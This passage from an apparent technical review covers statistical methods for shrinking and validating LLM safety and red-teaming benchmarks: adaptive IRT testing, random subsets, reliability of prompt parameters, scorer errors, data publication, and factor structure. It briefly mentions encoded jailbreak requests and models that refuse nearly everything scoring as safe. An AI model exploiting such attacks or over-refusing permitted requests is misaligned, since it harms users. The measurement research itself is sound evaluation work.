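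The earlier grouping example had three prompts: a phishing email to bank customers, a phishing email to hospital staff and a ransom note to hospital staff. Their similarities are 0.91 for the two phishing emails, 0.90 for the two hospital prompts and 0.70 for the remaining pair. The hospital email has the highest total similarity to all three prompts, including itself, at 1 + 0.91 + 0.90 = 2.81, so the program picks it first. Adding the ransom note raises the total by 0.10 and adding the bank email raises it by 0.09, so the ransom note comes second. The order of the prompts in the file doesn't affect the selection, unlike with the filters some researchers use to remove near-copies.

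Yao and colleagues tested the rule on 61,498 questions from 35 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use, with 18 models. With 80 questions in all, the predicted overall score was off by 5.0% of its value on average, compared with 8.4% for random questions. Within the five categories, the errors were larger, at 14% for the rule and 21% for random questions. The overall error is smaller because overestimates in one category can cancel underestimates in another. Picking the hardest questions gave an error of 69%.

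In the same study, response-based selection did poorly when few models were available. Facility location based on question properties learned from model responses had an error of 14.1% with 80 questions, worse than random choice. When Yao and colleagues learned these properties three times, from a different set of 12 models each time, the resulting similarities between questions sometimes barely agreed, with a correlation of only 0.30 on one benchmark. *Learning More from Less* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions based on a few earlier models. With ten questions, using each question's average result recovered the ranking better than using the full list of results, with a rank agreement of 0.64 compared with 0.57.

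Facility location has not been tested in the same way on harmful requests, and two features of the study may have helped it. Yao and colleagues embedded each question together with its answer or test code, which most red-teaming prompts don't have. They also used the results of 12 models to tune how many neighbors each question could cover, so the method relied partly on model responses.

A tester with access to a model's internals can also use them to estimate a benchmark's redundancy. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) does this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its redundancy measure is the sum of c_n over all values of n, divided by the number of features, where c_n is the average share of the benchmark's features that n random questions activate. The value is high when a few questions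 activate most of the features and further questions add little. Across 17 tests of ability, the measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how well random subsets preserved the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. It estimates how far a tester can shrink a benchmark but doesn't identify which prompts to keep.

### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tested the adaptive loop and the fixed subsets on six safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they set aside ten models at random and used the remaining models to calibrate the prompts and choose the subsets. They then compared the ten models' rankings on the short test and the full benchmark. They repeated this 70 to 100 times and averaged the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

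For most benchmarks, the table shows the smallest size tested at which the adaptive test reached an agreement of 0.90. On SafetyBench it never reached 0.90, so that row shows the largest size tested, about 3,000 prompts.

| Benchmark | Prompts used | Adaptive | Greedy Fisher | Total Fisher | Anchor points | Disagreement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
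| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | about 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The adaptive test used 80% to 99.9% fewer prompts on the benchmarks where it reached 0.90. This reduction applies only to models tested after calibration, because calibration requires a matrix of responses, and the AIR-Bench matrix alone contains about 467,000.

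Careful selection helped a lot on Anthropic Red Team, where most models respond safely to more than 95% of the prompts. A model with a 3% failure rate would fail only one or two of 51 random prompts, too few to place it among similar models. The adaptive test concentrates on the prompts that cause failures. Selecting prompts by total Fisher information did worst on this benchmark, probably because the prompts with the highest totals measure many of the same models.

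On HarmBench, randomly selected prompts did slightly better than adaptively selected ones. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the models vary too little on this benchmark for selection to matter, but they did not test this explanation.

Adaptive testing failed most clearly on SafetyBench. At 19 prompts, IRT-based selection reached an agreement of about 0.71, compared with 0.46 for random prompts. The adaptive test then stopped improving and was still at 0.70 with 68 prompts, while random selection passed 0.90 at about 556. The selection of prompts seems a more likely cause than the ability formula, because ranking models by estimated ability on random prompts also gave 0.97 at the largest size. Only 19 models remained for calibration after the ten had been set aside, which is very few for 11,435 prompts, and choosing evenly from four bands of difficulty raised the greedy method's agreement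 from 0.82 to 0.91. But the adaptive test worked better on WMDP, which also had 19 calibration models, so a shortage of models can't fully explain the failure.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a second study on eight benchmarks, using up to 192 models. Five of the benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests. The others include OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and TruthfulQA, which rewards truthful answers. They split the models at random 20 times, each time using three quarters for calibration and the rest for testing.

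Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mainly measured the error in predicting the full benchmark score, so their results apply to estimating a failure rate as well as to ranking models. Prompts chosen because models disagree on them exaggerate the differences between models. In the invented matrix, the four prompts on which models disagree give failure rates of 0%, 25%, 25%, 75% and 100%, while the full six give 17%, 33%, 33%, 67% and 83%. The researchers corrected for this by using the calibration models to fit a curve that converts a short test's results into a predicted full score. They applied the same correction to 100 random subsets of each size, which makes the comparison fair.

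Ten adaptively selected prompts predicted the scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones, and had a rank agreement of 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 prompts, the advantage shrank to 4% to 21%. With 50, random selection predicted the score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

The two studies differ on whether adaptive selection beats random selection on HarmBench at about ten prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues found the same rank agreement, 0.88, for both methods at nine prompts. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a 296-prompt set instead of 400, tested a different and larger group of models, and measured score error instead of rank order. Any of these could explain the difference, so the advantage of adaptive testing on HarmBench may not carry over to other groups of models.

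Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed tests of 25 prompts, one for each of three abilities they found across the eight benchmarks.

| Ability | Reduction in error compared with random | Rank agreement, selected prompts | Rank agreement, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 24% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 15% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 3% | 0.89 | 0.87 |

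Prompt selection made a substantial difference to the truthfulness ranking but hardly any to contextual harm. Adaptive testing did better on a combined score for all eight benchmarks. In that score, OR-Bench-Hard results were reversed because the benchmark rewards the opposite tendency to the refusal tests. At 25 prompts, adaptive testing's error was 22% lower than random selection's, and random selection needed about 55 prompts to reach the same error.

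### Why random subsets do so well

The precision of a random subset depends almost entirely on how many prompts it contains, and hardly at all on the size of the benchmark. For k prompts drawn from N, the standard error of a model's failure rate is

σ × √[(N − k) / (k(N − 1))],

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results across prompts. At a failure rate of 20%, 50 random prompts give a standard error of 5.6 percentage points if the benchmark has 5,694 prompts and 5.3 if it has 400. The first test skips 99% of its benchmark and the second 88%, yet they are about equally precise. A percentage saving therefore says more about the size of the benchmark than about the method of selection. On AIR-Bench, random selection had nearly caught up with the adaptive test at 38 prompts, with an agreement of 0.93 compared with 0.94. Most of the 99.9% saving there was available without any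 calibration.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows that most random subsets give small errors but a few give much larger ones. Models tend to fail on the same prompts, so a draw with too many difficult prompts makes all of them look worse. For M models with an average correlation r between their results, the standard deviation of this shared shift is the standard error above multiplied by √(r + (1 − r)/M).

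Suppose r is 0.3 and the tester runs 50 of the 5,694 prompts on many models. The shared shift then has a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and about one draw in twenty moves the models' average failure rate by more than six points. Testing more models doesn't reduce this shift, because the same prompts are used for all of them. An unlucky draw is less of a problem for ranking models than for estimating their failure rates, because the shared shift cancels out when models are compared. The error in the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 6.7 points, compared with 8.0 if their results were unrelated.

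Ling and colleagues propose an easy safeguard called BestRand. The tester runs a few models on a large pool of prompts, draws many random subsets, and keeps the one on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. The tester then runs new models on only that subset.

They compared it with other methods on 70 tests of ability, 44 of them text benchmarks. The table gives the average error in percentage points on the text benchmarks.

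| Method | 2% of questions kept | 10% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 7.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Anchor points | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| BestRand | 6.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Random selection matched or beat two well-known methods at all three sizes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to anchor points, which are designed to preserve the ranking rather than the score.

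Carefully selected subsets can predict full scores much better than random ones when a large leaderboard provides the responses. Wang and colleagues developed a search that starts with random subsets, combines the best ones, makes small changes and repeats, keeping the subsets that best predict full scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 100 questions chosen this way had an error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.9 for random questions and 2.4 for metabench, another selection method. The search had the lowest error on all five benchmarks at every subset size tested, from 50 to 500 questions. Metabench beat random selection less consistently, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, random questions did better at seven of the ten sizes.

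Such methods learn from past models, so they may fail on a new model that is unlike them. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested this on seven datasets by using 30 weaker models to choose questions, then testing the strongest 30% of models. Random selection beat every informed method except one, and that one did much worse when the old and new models were alike. A developer testing a model that is safer than its predecessors faces a similar situation, so it is sensible to check any informed subset against a random one.

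### What a high rank agreement can hide

An agreement of 0.90 sounds nearly perfect, but it allows important mistakes when there are only ten models. The Spearman correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Suppose a short test swaps first with second, third with fourth and so on down the list. All ten models are in the wrong place, but each is off by only one, so Σd² is 10 and the agreement is 0.94. Or suppose the safest model drops to fourth and the next three each move up one place. Then Σd² is 12 and the agreement is 0.93, although a buyer who trusts the short test will choose the wrong model. The figures from Spagliardi and colleagues are also averages over many groups of ten, so some groups fared worse.

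Agreement also depends on how much the models differ. If a test of 50 independent prompts has a standard error of 5.7 points and the models' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the measured and true rates have a correlation of 0.96. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 3 points and the standard error is the same, the correlation is only 0.47. The 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues range from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ranking such a varied group is much easier than deciding which of two successive versions of one model is safer.

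Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, propose a way to measure how reliably a short test ranks models. They group pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full test, and find the smallest gap at which the short test puts at least 80% of pairs in the right order. They apply this measure to four tests of ability, using hundreds of models from public leaderboards.

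With ten questions, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or less than 6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Most methods needed much larger gaps, such as 12.5 points for tinyBenchmarks and 20 for random selection on MMLU. With about 250 questions, random selection was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could separate models 2 points apart.

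Anchor points did best at ten questions and worst at 1,000. Yauney and colleagues suspect the clusters became too uneven in size. When they chose 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 47% of the clusters contained a single question, and the largest tenth contained half of all the questions.

The rank correlation can miss differences that this measure reveals. With ten MMLU-Pro questions, tinyBenchmarks and random selection had the same overall rank correlation, but tinyBenchmarks could separate models that were closer together. Yauney and colleagues used Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, for which (τ + 1)/2 is the share of model pairs in the right order. A τ of 0.74 means that 87% of pairs are in the right order, but a buyer choosing between two models can't tell from it whether that pair is among the other 13%.

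The models being compared are likely to include close competitors. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 models of the same size, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, no method could reliably order models less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs within 2 points. The best model was easier to identify than the order of the mid-ranked models, because it scored well above most of the others.

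The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Using 40 prompts per benchmark, they could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one of eight benchmarks. This is easier than ranking models, because a pair needs to differ on only one benchmark and the tester can use up to 320 prompts in total.

The two models in each of the other 41 pairs had equal ability, but in a typical pair they got different results on 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 prompts. Some of these differences are noise, because repeated runs of the same model also differed, on 2.8% of prompts in one benchmark and 25% in another. But noise at those rates would probably account for well under half of the differences. A developer therefore can't assume that two models share the same weaknesses just because they have the same ability.

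## How reliable are these estimates, and what can be said of a new prompt?

Adaptive tests and several of the fixed subsets above depend on estimates of each prompt's difficulty and discrimination. These estimates are rough because most safety benchmarks have results from only a few models, and a new prompt has no estimates. The errors matter most when a tester ranks models with an adaptive test, while measuring a failure rate on randomly drawn prompts doesn't require the estimates.

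### Few models, many prompts

Safety benchmarks have far more prompts than models, whereas a large exam has thousands of candidates and perhaps a few dozen questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' matrix has 5,067 usable prompts and at most 192 models. The fitting program must therefore estimate two properties for each prompt, over 10,000 in total, using fewer than 200 ones and zeros per prompt.

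The table shows the resulting standard errors for two invented prompts, both with a true discrimination of 1. Half of the models fail the first prompt, which has a difficulty of 0, and 7% fail the second, which has a difficulty of −3. The calculation assumes every model's ability is already known, so real errors would be larger.

| Models | Difficulty, half fail | Discrimination, half fail | Difficulty, 7% fail | Discrimination, 7% fail |
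|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 77 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.51 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

With 77 models, only about five fail the second prompt, so the program can barely estimate its difficulty. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found the same square-root pattern in simulations with up to 1,000 models. They also note that sending a prompt to one model repeatedly may reduce the noise in that model's result but does not add another model.

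Related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analyzed 1,000 models from a public leaderboard and found only 869 distinct ones, which fell into 50 combinations of model family and size. The difficulty estimates were still very stable at that scale, and those from two random groups of 500 models correlated at 0.99. Safety studies use far fewer models, with the same kind of overlap. For example, 36 of the 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are versions of Alibaba's Qwen.

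The fit can break down when there are very few models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried the two-parameter model on 15 language models. The program had not converged after 333 iterations, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. The paper cites a customary minimum of 200 test-takers, and even the 192-model study falls just short of that.

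One remedy is to estimate only difficulty and assume that all prompts have the same discrimination, as the Rasch model does. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on 22 datasets with 172 models. Adding discrimination did not improve the predictions, probably because there were too few models. As noted earlier, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination. But by BIC, a criterion that penalizes additional parameters more heavily, the Rasch model was better on seven of their eight benchmarks. Both results make sense if prompts differ in discrimination but the estimates for individual prompts are too noisy to be much use.

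### Regularization and the split-half test

Discrimination is especially hard to estimate when a prompt perfectly separates the lower-ability models from the higher-ability ones. Suppose five models have abilities of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and only the two lowest fail a prompt. If the prompt's difficulty is −0.25, this pattern has a probability of 24% at a discrimination of 2, 85% at 10 and almost 100% at 50. A program that chooses the discrimination that makes the observed replies most probable will therefore keep raising it, although five replies are weak evidence that the prompt separates models so sharply.

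Regularization adds a penalty for extreme values, so the program chooses one only when the replies strongly support it. In this example, if the program subtracts ½(ln a)² from the logarithm of the probability, where a is the discrimination, the best value of a is about 2.8. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a penalty of this type for discrimination and another that limits difficulty. The second penalty is useful because, in the 15-model fit above, a penalty on discrimination alone kept discrimination below 2 but still allowed extreme abilities and difficulties.

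They tested the effect by randomly splitting the models in half and fitting each half separately. They picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other, averaging over ten splits. The last column shows the square of the retention after regularization, because information grows with the square of discrimination.

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained, no regularization | Discrimination retained, with regularization | Information retained, with regularization |
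|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% | 46% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% | 58% |

Some loss is inevitable because a prompt can reach the top 25 partly by chance, and the same chance effects won't fully recur with other models. Regularization removes much of the exaggeration but not all. If an adaptive test used only the top AdvBench prompts, its true standard error would be roughly 1.5 times the reported one, and a rule that ends the test at a chosen standard error would end it too soon. The full set of models should give better estimates than either half.

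The savings described in the previous section don't depend on these standard errors, because the researchers measured rank agreement and score error on models they had left out of the calibration.

### When the fitting programs fail

Nobody knows the true difficulty of a real prompt, so the direct way to test a fitting program is to simulate replies from known values and see whether the program recovers them. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, did this under 18,000 conditions, with question properties and model abilities derived from six language-model benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods:

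- marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which averages over the abilities each model might have
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values at random
- variational inference, which replaces the exact calculation with a faster approximation
- a neural network with separate branches for models and questions

Classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Methods that could handle that size could give unreliable rankings and estimates of question properties when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Safety benchmarks can have both problems. On Anthropic Red Team, for example, most models gave safe replies more than 95% of the time.

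In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) report that, with real data from 2,211 models, the classical program mirt could fit benchmarks of 541 and 756 questions but failed on all four larger ones, which had between 1,192 and 12,032. In their simulations, the variational program py-irt was much less accurate than the alternatives. Qu and colleagues were promoting a faster method of their own, but their results suggest that more models alone won't solve the problem. They note that classical programs are sensitive to questions that nearly every model answers the same way, and safety benchmarks contain many such prompts.

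Some fitting failures are easy to detect. Without regularization, the fits by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached the maximum number of rounds on most benchmarks. On several, a four-parameter version also fitted worse than the three-parameter version it contains, which is impossible if the program has found the best solution. A tester should check for both signs and also repeat the split-half test, since a program can converge on a solution that is mostly noise.

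### A later generation of models

A prompt's difficulty and discrimination depend on the set of models used to estimate them. Part of this dependence is only a matter of scale, because the program sets the models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Suppose a prompt has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, and the next generation of models has an average ability of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the old scale. A new calibration would give the same prompt a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. The tester can convert one scale to the other if some models or prompts appear in both calibrations.

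No conversion between the old and new difficulty scales works if some prompts change relative to others. For example, when developers train models to recognize one kind of disguise, prompts that use it become easier while the rest don't change. If only the scale has changed, plotting the old difficulties against the new ones should give roughly a straight line, and prompts far from that line need recalibrating.

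Exam developers routinely watch for such shifts, partly because they can reveal leaked questions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, recommend the same practice for AI benchmarks. Their example is RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test of toxic language. By 2023 it could no longer separate several versions of GPT, but safety researchers continued to use it after 2024.

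The split-half test and the correlation of 0.99 on MMLU both compare random groups from the same set of models, so neither addresses this problem. A more relevant test would be to calibrate prompts on older models and check the predictions on newer ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the same prompts will stay informative for future models.

A calibration can also go out of date when a model changes but keeps the same name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent TruthfulQA questions to one online model twice, two months apart. Its results differed on 33.6% of the questions, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation.

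### Faulty prompts and scorer errors

Random scorer errors make a prompt look less discriminating than it is. If a scorer catches a share t of unsafe replies and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, a prompt with a true probability P of a safe reply gets a safe label with probability

(1 − t) + (t − f)P.

The recorded probability therefore increases with ability only t − f times as steeply as the true one. Maple and colleagues measured error rates that give t = 0.836 and f = 0.379 on replies to 15 requests. With such a scorer, the information from a prompt with a discrimination of 2 would fall from 1.00 to 0.22 for a model whose ability matches the prompt's difficulty. A fitting program would underestimate the prompt's discrimination because of the scorer's errors.

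Systematic scoring errors can inflate estimates of a prompt's discrimination. Suppose a scorer looks for stock refusal phrases and one family of models words its refusals differently. The scorer would mark that family's refusals as unsafe on prompt after prompt. These prompts would separate that family from the others and could get high discrimination estimates, although they measure phrasing rather than safety.

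Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found a comparable artifact in a test of simple deduction about which animals fear which. When they grouped its 1,000 questions by the pattern of models' results, the three resulting groups depended on which animal was the correct answer. Models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name as well as in their reasoning.

A harmless prompt can also look like a good one. If a benchmark counts every refusal as safe, a model that refuses nearly everything will pass the earlier question about dating apps, and a more sensible model that answers it will fail. The prompt can then have a high discrimination because cautious models do better on it, as they do on the other prompts, and someone has to read the prompt to find the fault.

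Response patterns are better at exposing wrong answer keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) studied 114 models on seven benchmarks, including tests of whether a model can pick the better of two replies. It fitted each question's curve twice, first assuming that an extremely able model would always match the key and then that it never would, and treated the key as suspect if the second assumption fit better.

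Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had the wrong key, not counting questions with no single best answer. Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to reach these verdicts from the judgments of several strong models, so the check is not fully independent of the models' disagreement with the key. The method also needs a reasonable number of models. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with wrong keys was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

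Red-teaming prompts usually have a scorer's label instead of an answer key, so the equivalent warning sign is a prompt that safer models fail more often, as described earlier. The scorer may be at fault, but the labels can also be correct. If a request is encoded, for example, a weak model may fail to decode it and reply harmlessly, while a stronger and generally safer model decodes it and complies. Land and Bikel likewise treat their flagged questions as a list for people to review, not as proven errors.

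### Predicting a prompt's difficulty before testing it

A tester could estimate a new prompt's difficulty from its text. Truong and colleagues trained a program to do this using the embeddings of questions that models had already answered. They used 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, including the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. They report that the predicted difficulties worked about as well as those from ordinary calibration and took far fewer resources to produce.

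Such predictions are less reliable for a new kind of question. For each of 11 collections, covering subjects such as factual recall and mathematics, Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, trained a predictor on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest and on the other collections. They measured accuracy by AUC, here the chance that a question the model got right has a higher predicted score than one it got wrong. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

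Within a collection, the predictor ranked questions well for a given model, but across collections its AUC was much closer to 0.5. Shang and colleagues report the 90th percentile across models, so about nine in ten models scored lower than that. Predictions of which models would do best on a new question held up better across collections, but a tester can often make those predictions just by knowing which models are generally strong.

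Red teamers often write a new prompt to try a new harm or a new disguise, so the poor results across collections are probably the more relevant ones. However, Shang and colleagues did not test new jailbreaks specifically.

Asking a language model to judge difficulty is not a dependable alternative. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026), which used questions from Brazil's national secondary-school exam, concludes that models can screen questions cheaply but are "not yet reliable oracles of difficulty". It recommends a small trial with test-takers before a question counts toward a score.

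The simplest way to predict a new prompt's difficulty from its text is to use the difficulty of the most similar calibrated prompts. This is a reasonable starting guess, but it can be far off even for rewordings of the same request, which should be the easiest case. In the earlier results, when one wording drew an unsafe reply, another wording did so only about 62% of the time.

### Trying the prompt on a few models

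A few replies can correct a poor prediction of a new prompt's difficulty, provided the models vary in ability. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes the same point about variety and runs each question up to 32 times per model to get a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. The tester should choose models with known abilities and hold those abilities fixed while estimating the prompt's difficulty.

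Suppose a tester estimates a new prompt's difficulty from its text as 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and knows that its discrimination is 2. One reply from each of five models with abilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.58. Five models that all had an ability of 2 would reduce it only to about 0.86, because nearly all of them would respond safely. Five replies provide very little information about discrimination, so in practice the tester would have to borrow a typical value from similar prompts.

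A single model can also be fitted to both prompt text and replies. *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* (2026) does this for human tests, where ordinary calibration often takes hundreds of responses per question. Exam developers usually collect those responses in a pilot phase, before the question affects anyone's score. A red team could do the same by adding a few unscored new prompts to each routine test.

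### What an uncertain prompt is worth

A tester who calculates how much information a new prompt will provide from its predicted difficulty, and treats that prediction as exact, will overestimate the information. If a model responds safely, the model may be safe or the prompt may be easier than predicted, and the tester can't tell which from one reply.

To allow for this, the tester first averages the probability of a safe reply over all the difficulties the prompt might have. If Q(θ) is that average for a model of ability θ, and Q′(θ) is how steeply it rises with ability, the information is

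I(θ) = Q′(θ)² / [Q(θ)(1 − Q(θ))].

When the difficulty is known exactly, this formula is the same as the earlier one. The table gives its values for a prompt with a discrimination of 2 and a model whose ability equals the predicted difficulty.

| What the tester knows | Standard deviation of difficulty | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difficulty | 0 | 1.00 |
| Text and five varied models | 0.58 | 0.62 |
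| Text and five models of ability 2 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Text only | 1 | 0.37 |
| Almost nothing | 2 | 0.13 |

A fully calibrated prompt with a discrimination of 1 would provide 0.25 units of information for the same model. The new prompt is therefore more informative than this less discriminating one if the text predicts its difficulty to within about one unit, but not if the uncertainty is two units. Averaging the information itself over the possible difficulties would give 0.61 instead of 0.37 in the text-only row, which is too high because it assumes that the tester will later learn the true difficulty.

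The loss is greatest in adaptive tests, where different models receive different prompts. If every model receives the same new prompt, an error in the prompt's estimated difficulty shifts all their estimates in the same direction, so it affects the ranking much less. Someone looking for failures needs neither parameter. They need to know how likely the prompt is to draw an unsafe reply from the model they are testing, and sending the prompt usually takes fewer resources than predicting the result.

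### Publishing the response to every prompt

Most of the checks above require each model's result on each prompt, but many developers publish only an overall score. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues compare this to reporting an exam average without the evidence needed to judge the questions. They have started a public repository, OpenEval, with over 225,000 questions from 64 datasets and more than 8 million scored responses. Most of its material comes from two general leaderboards, so it only partly relieves the shortage of safety data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their responses and scores for the eight safety benchmarks.

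Sharing results also reduces the work of later checks. Land and Bikel, who released their response data, point out that maintainers can add newer models' results to a matrix and search again for faulty questions without rerunning the older models. Laboratories could also pool results from more models than any of them could test alone, if they used the same prompts, settings and scorer.

The main objection to publishing test questions is that developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores meaningless. Some researchers therefore favor encrypting test data or keeping it behind closed interfaces. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between those who have the data and everyone else, and that detailed results help outsiders detect contamination. That argument is weaker for red teaming, because attackers could learn from a complete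 release which prompts work on which models, and the release could include the harmful replies themselves.

A red team could publish the binary scores under coded prompt names, along with the date, model version and scorer, and give the text of the prompts and replies only to vetted researchers. Outsiders could then fit item response theory (IRT) models, run the split-half test and look for drift. They could also flag suspicious prompts, but someone with access to the text would have to check whether the scores reflected a scorer error or a real failure.

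## Do different safety benchmarks measure different things?

Testers often run several safety benchmarks on a model and average the results. If two benchmarks always rank models in the same order, one of them is redundant for ranking, even if they share no prompts. Both are still useful for finding failures, because a model may fail on a request that appears in only one of them. Most research compares rankings, and it suggests that safety benchmarks measure at least two different things. It is still unclear how much of the difference comes from the prompts and how much from the scorers.

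### Three ways to compare benchmarks

The simplest method is to correlate two benchmarks' scores across the same models. The correlation doesn't reflect overall difficulty, so a benchmark that models fail 5% of the time can correlate perfectly with one that they fail 50% of the time. It is also imprecise with few models. If the models are unrelated, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.91 with 7 models, from 0.04 to 0.78 with 18, and from 0.36 to 0.62 with 134.

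Noise lowers correlations too. If two benchmarks measure the same property but 20% of the variation in each set of scores is noise, their correlation will be about 0.80, not 1. A low correlation may therefore mean that two benchmarks measure different things, or only that their scores are noisy.

Pairwise correlations can miss a benchmark that several others duplicate jointly. Suppose the score on benchmark C is the sum of the scores on A and B, which are uncorrelated and equally spread. C has a correlation of only 0.71 with each, yet the two together predict it perfectly. Predicting each benchmark from all the rest can catch this. Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, did so for 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and robotic reasoning. They left out one model at a time, fitted a regression to the other models and predicted the missing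 score. Depending on the test, the other 11 accounted for between 32% and 73% of the variation in scores. They caution that the unpredictable part may be noise as well as unique content.

Factor analysis identifies a few hidden variables, called factors, that could produce all the correlations between the benchmarks. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly its scores rise or fall as that factor increases. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Three benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.7 would have correlations of 0.72, −0.63 and −0.56, and factor analysis estimates the loadings from such correlations. The factor explains a share of the variance equal to the average squared loading, here 65%.

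A quicker summary is the effective dimension, which Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, apply to AI benchmarks. Its formula is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance along one of the independent directions in which models' scores vary. For k benchmarks with scores scaled to the same spread, this simplifies to

k / [1 + (k − 1)q],

where q is the average squared correlation between pairs. The result is 1 if every pair correlates perfectly and k if no pair correlates at all.

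In the three-benchmark example, q is 0.41 and the effective dimension is 1.65, although a single factor produced all the correlations. The effective dimension exceeds 1 because each benchmark has its own variation, including noise. Sha and Zhao therefore treat the effective dimension as an upper limit on a suite's breadth rather than a count of factors. On a public leaderboard that scores 4,576 models on six benchmarks of general ability, they found an effective dimension of 1.7.

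### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each of eight safety benchmarks. They then applied factor analysis to the correlations between the eight sets of estimates, using the 134 models that had a valid score on every prompt. Three factors explained 77% of the variance.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scorer | Factor |
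|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
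| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | String matching | Contextual harm |

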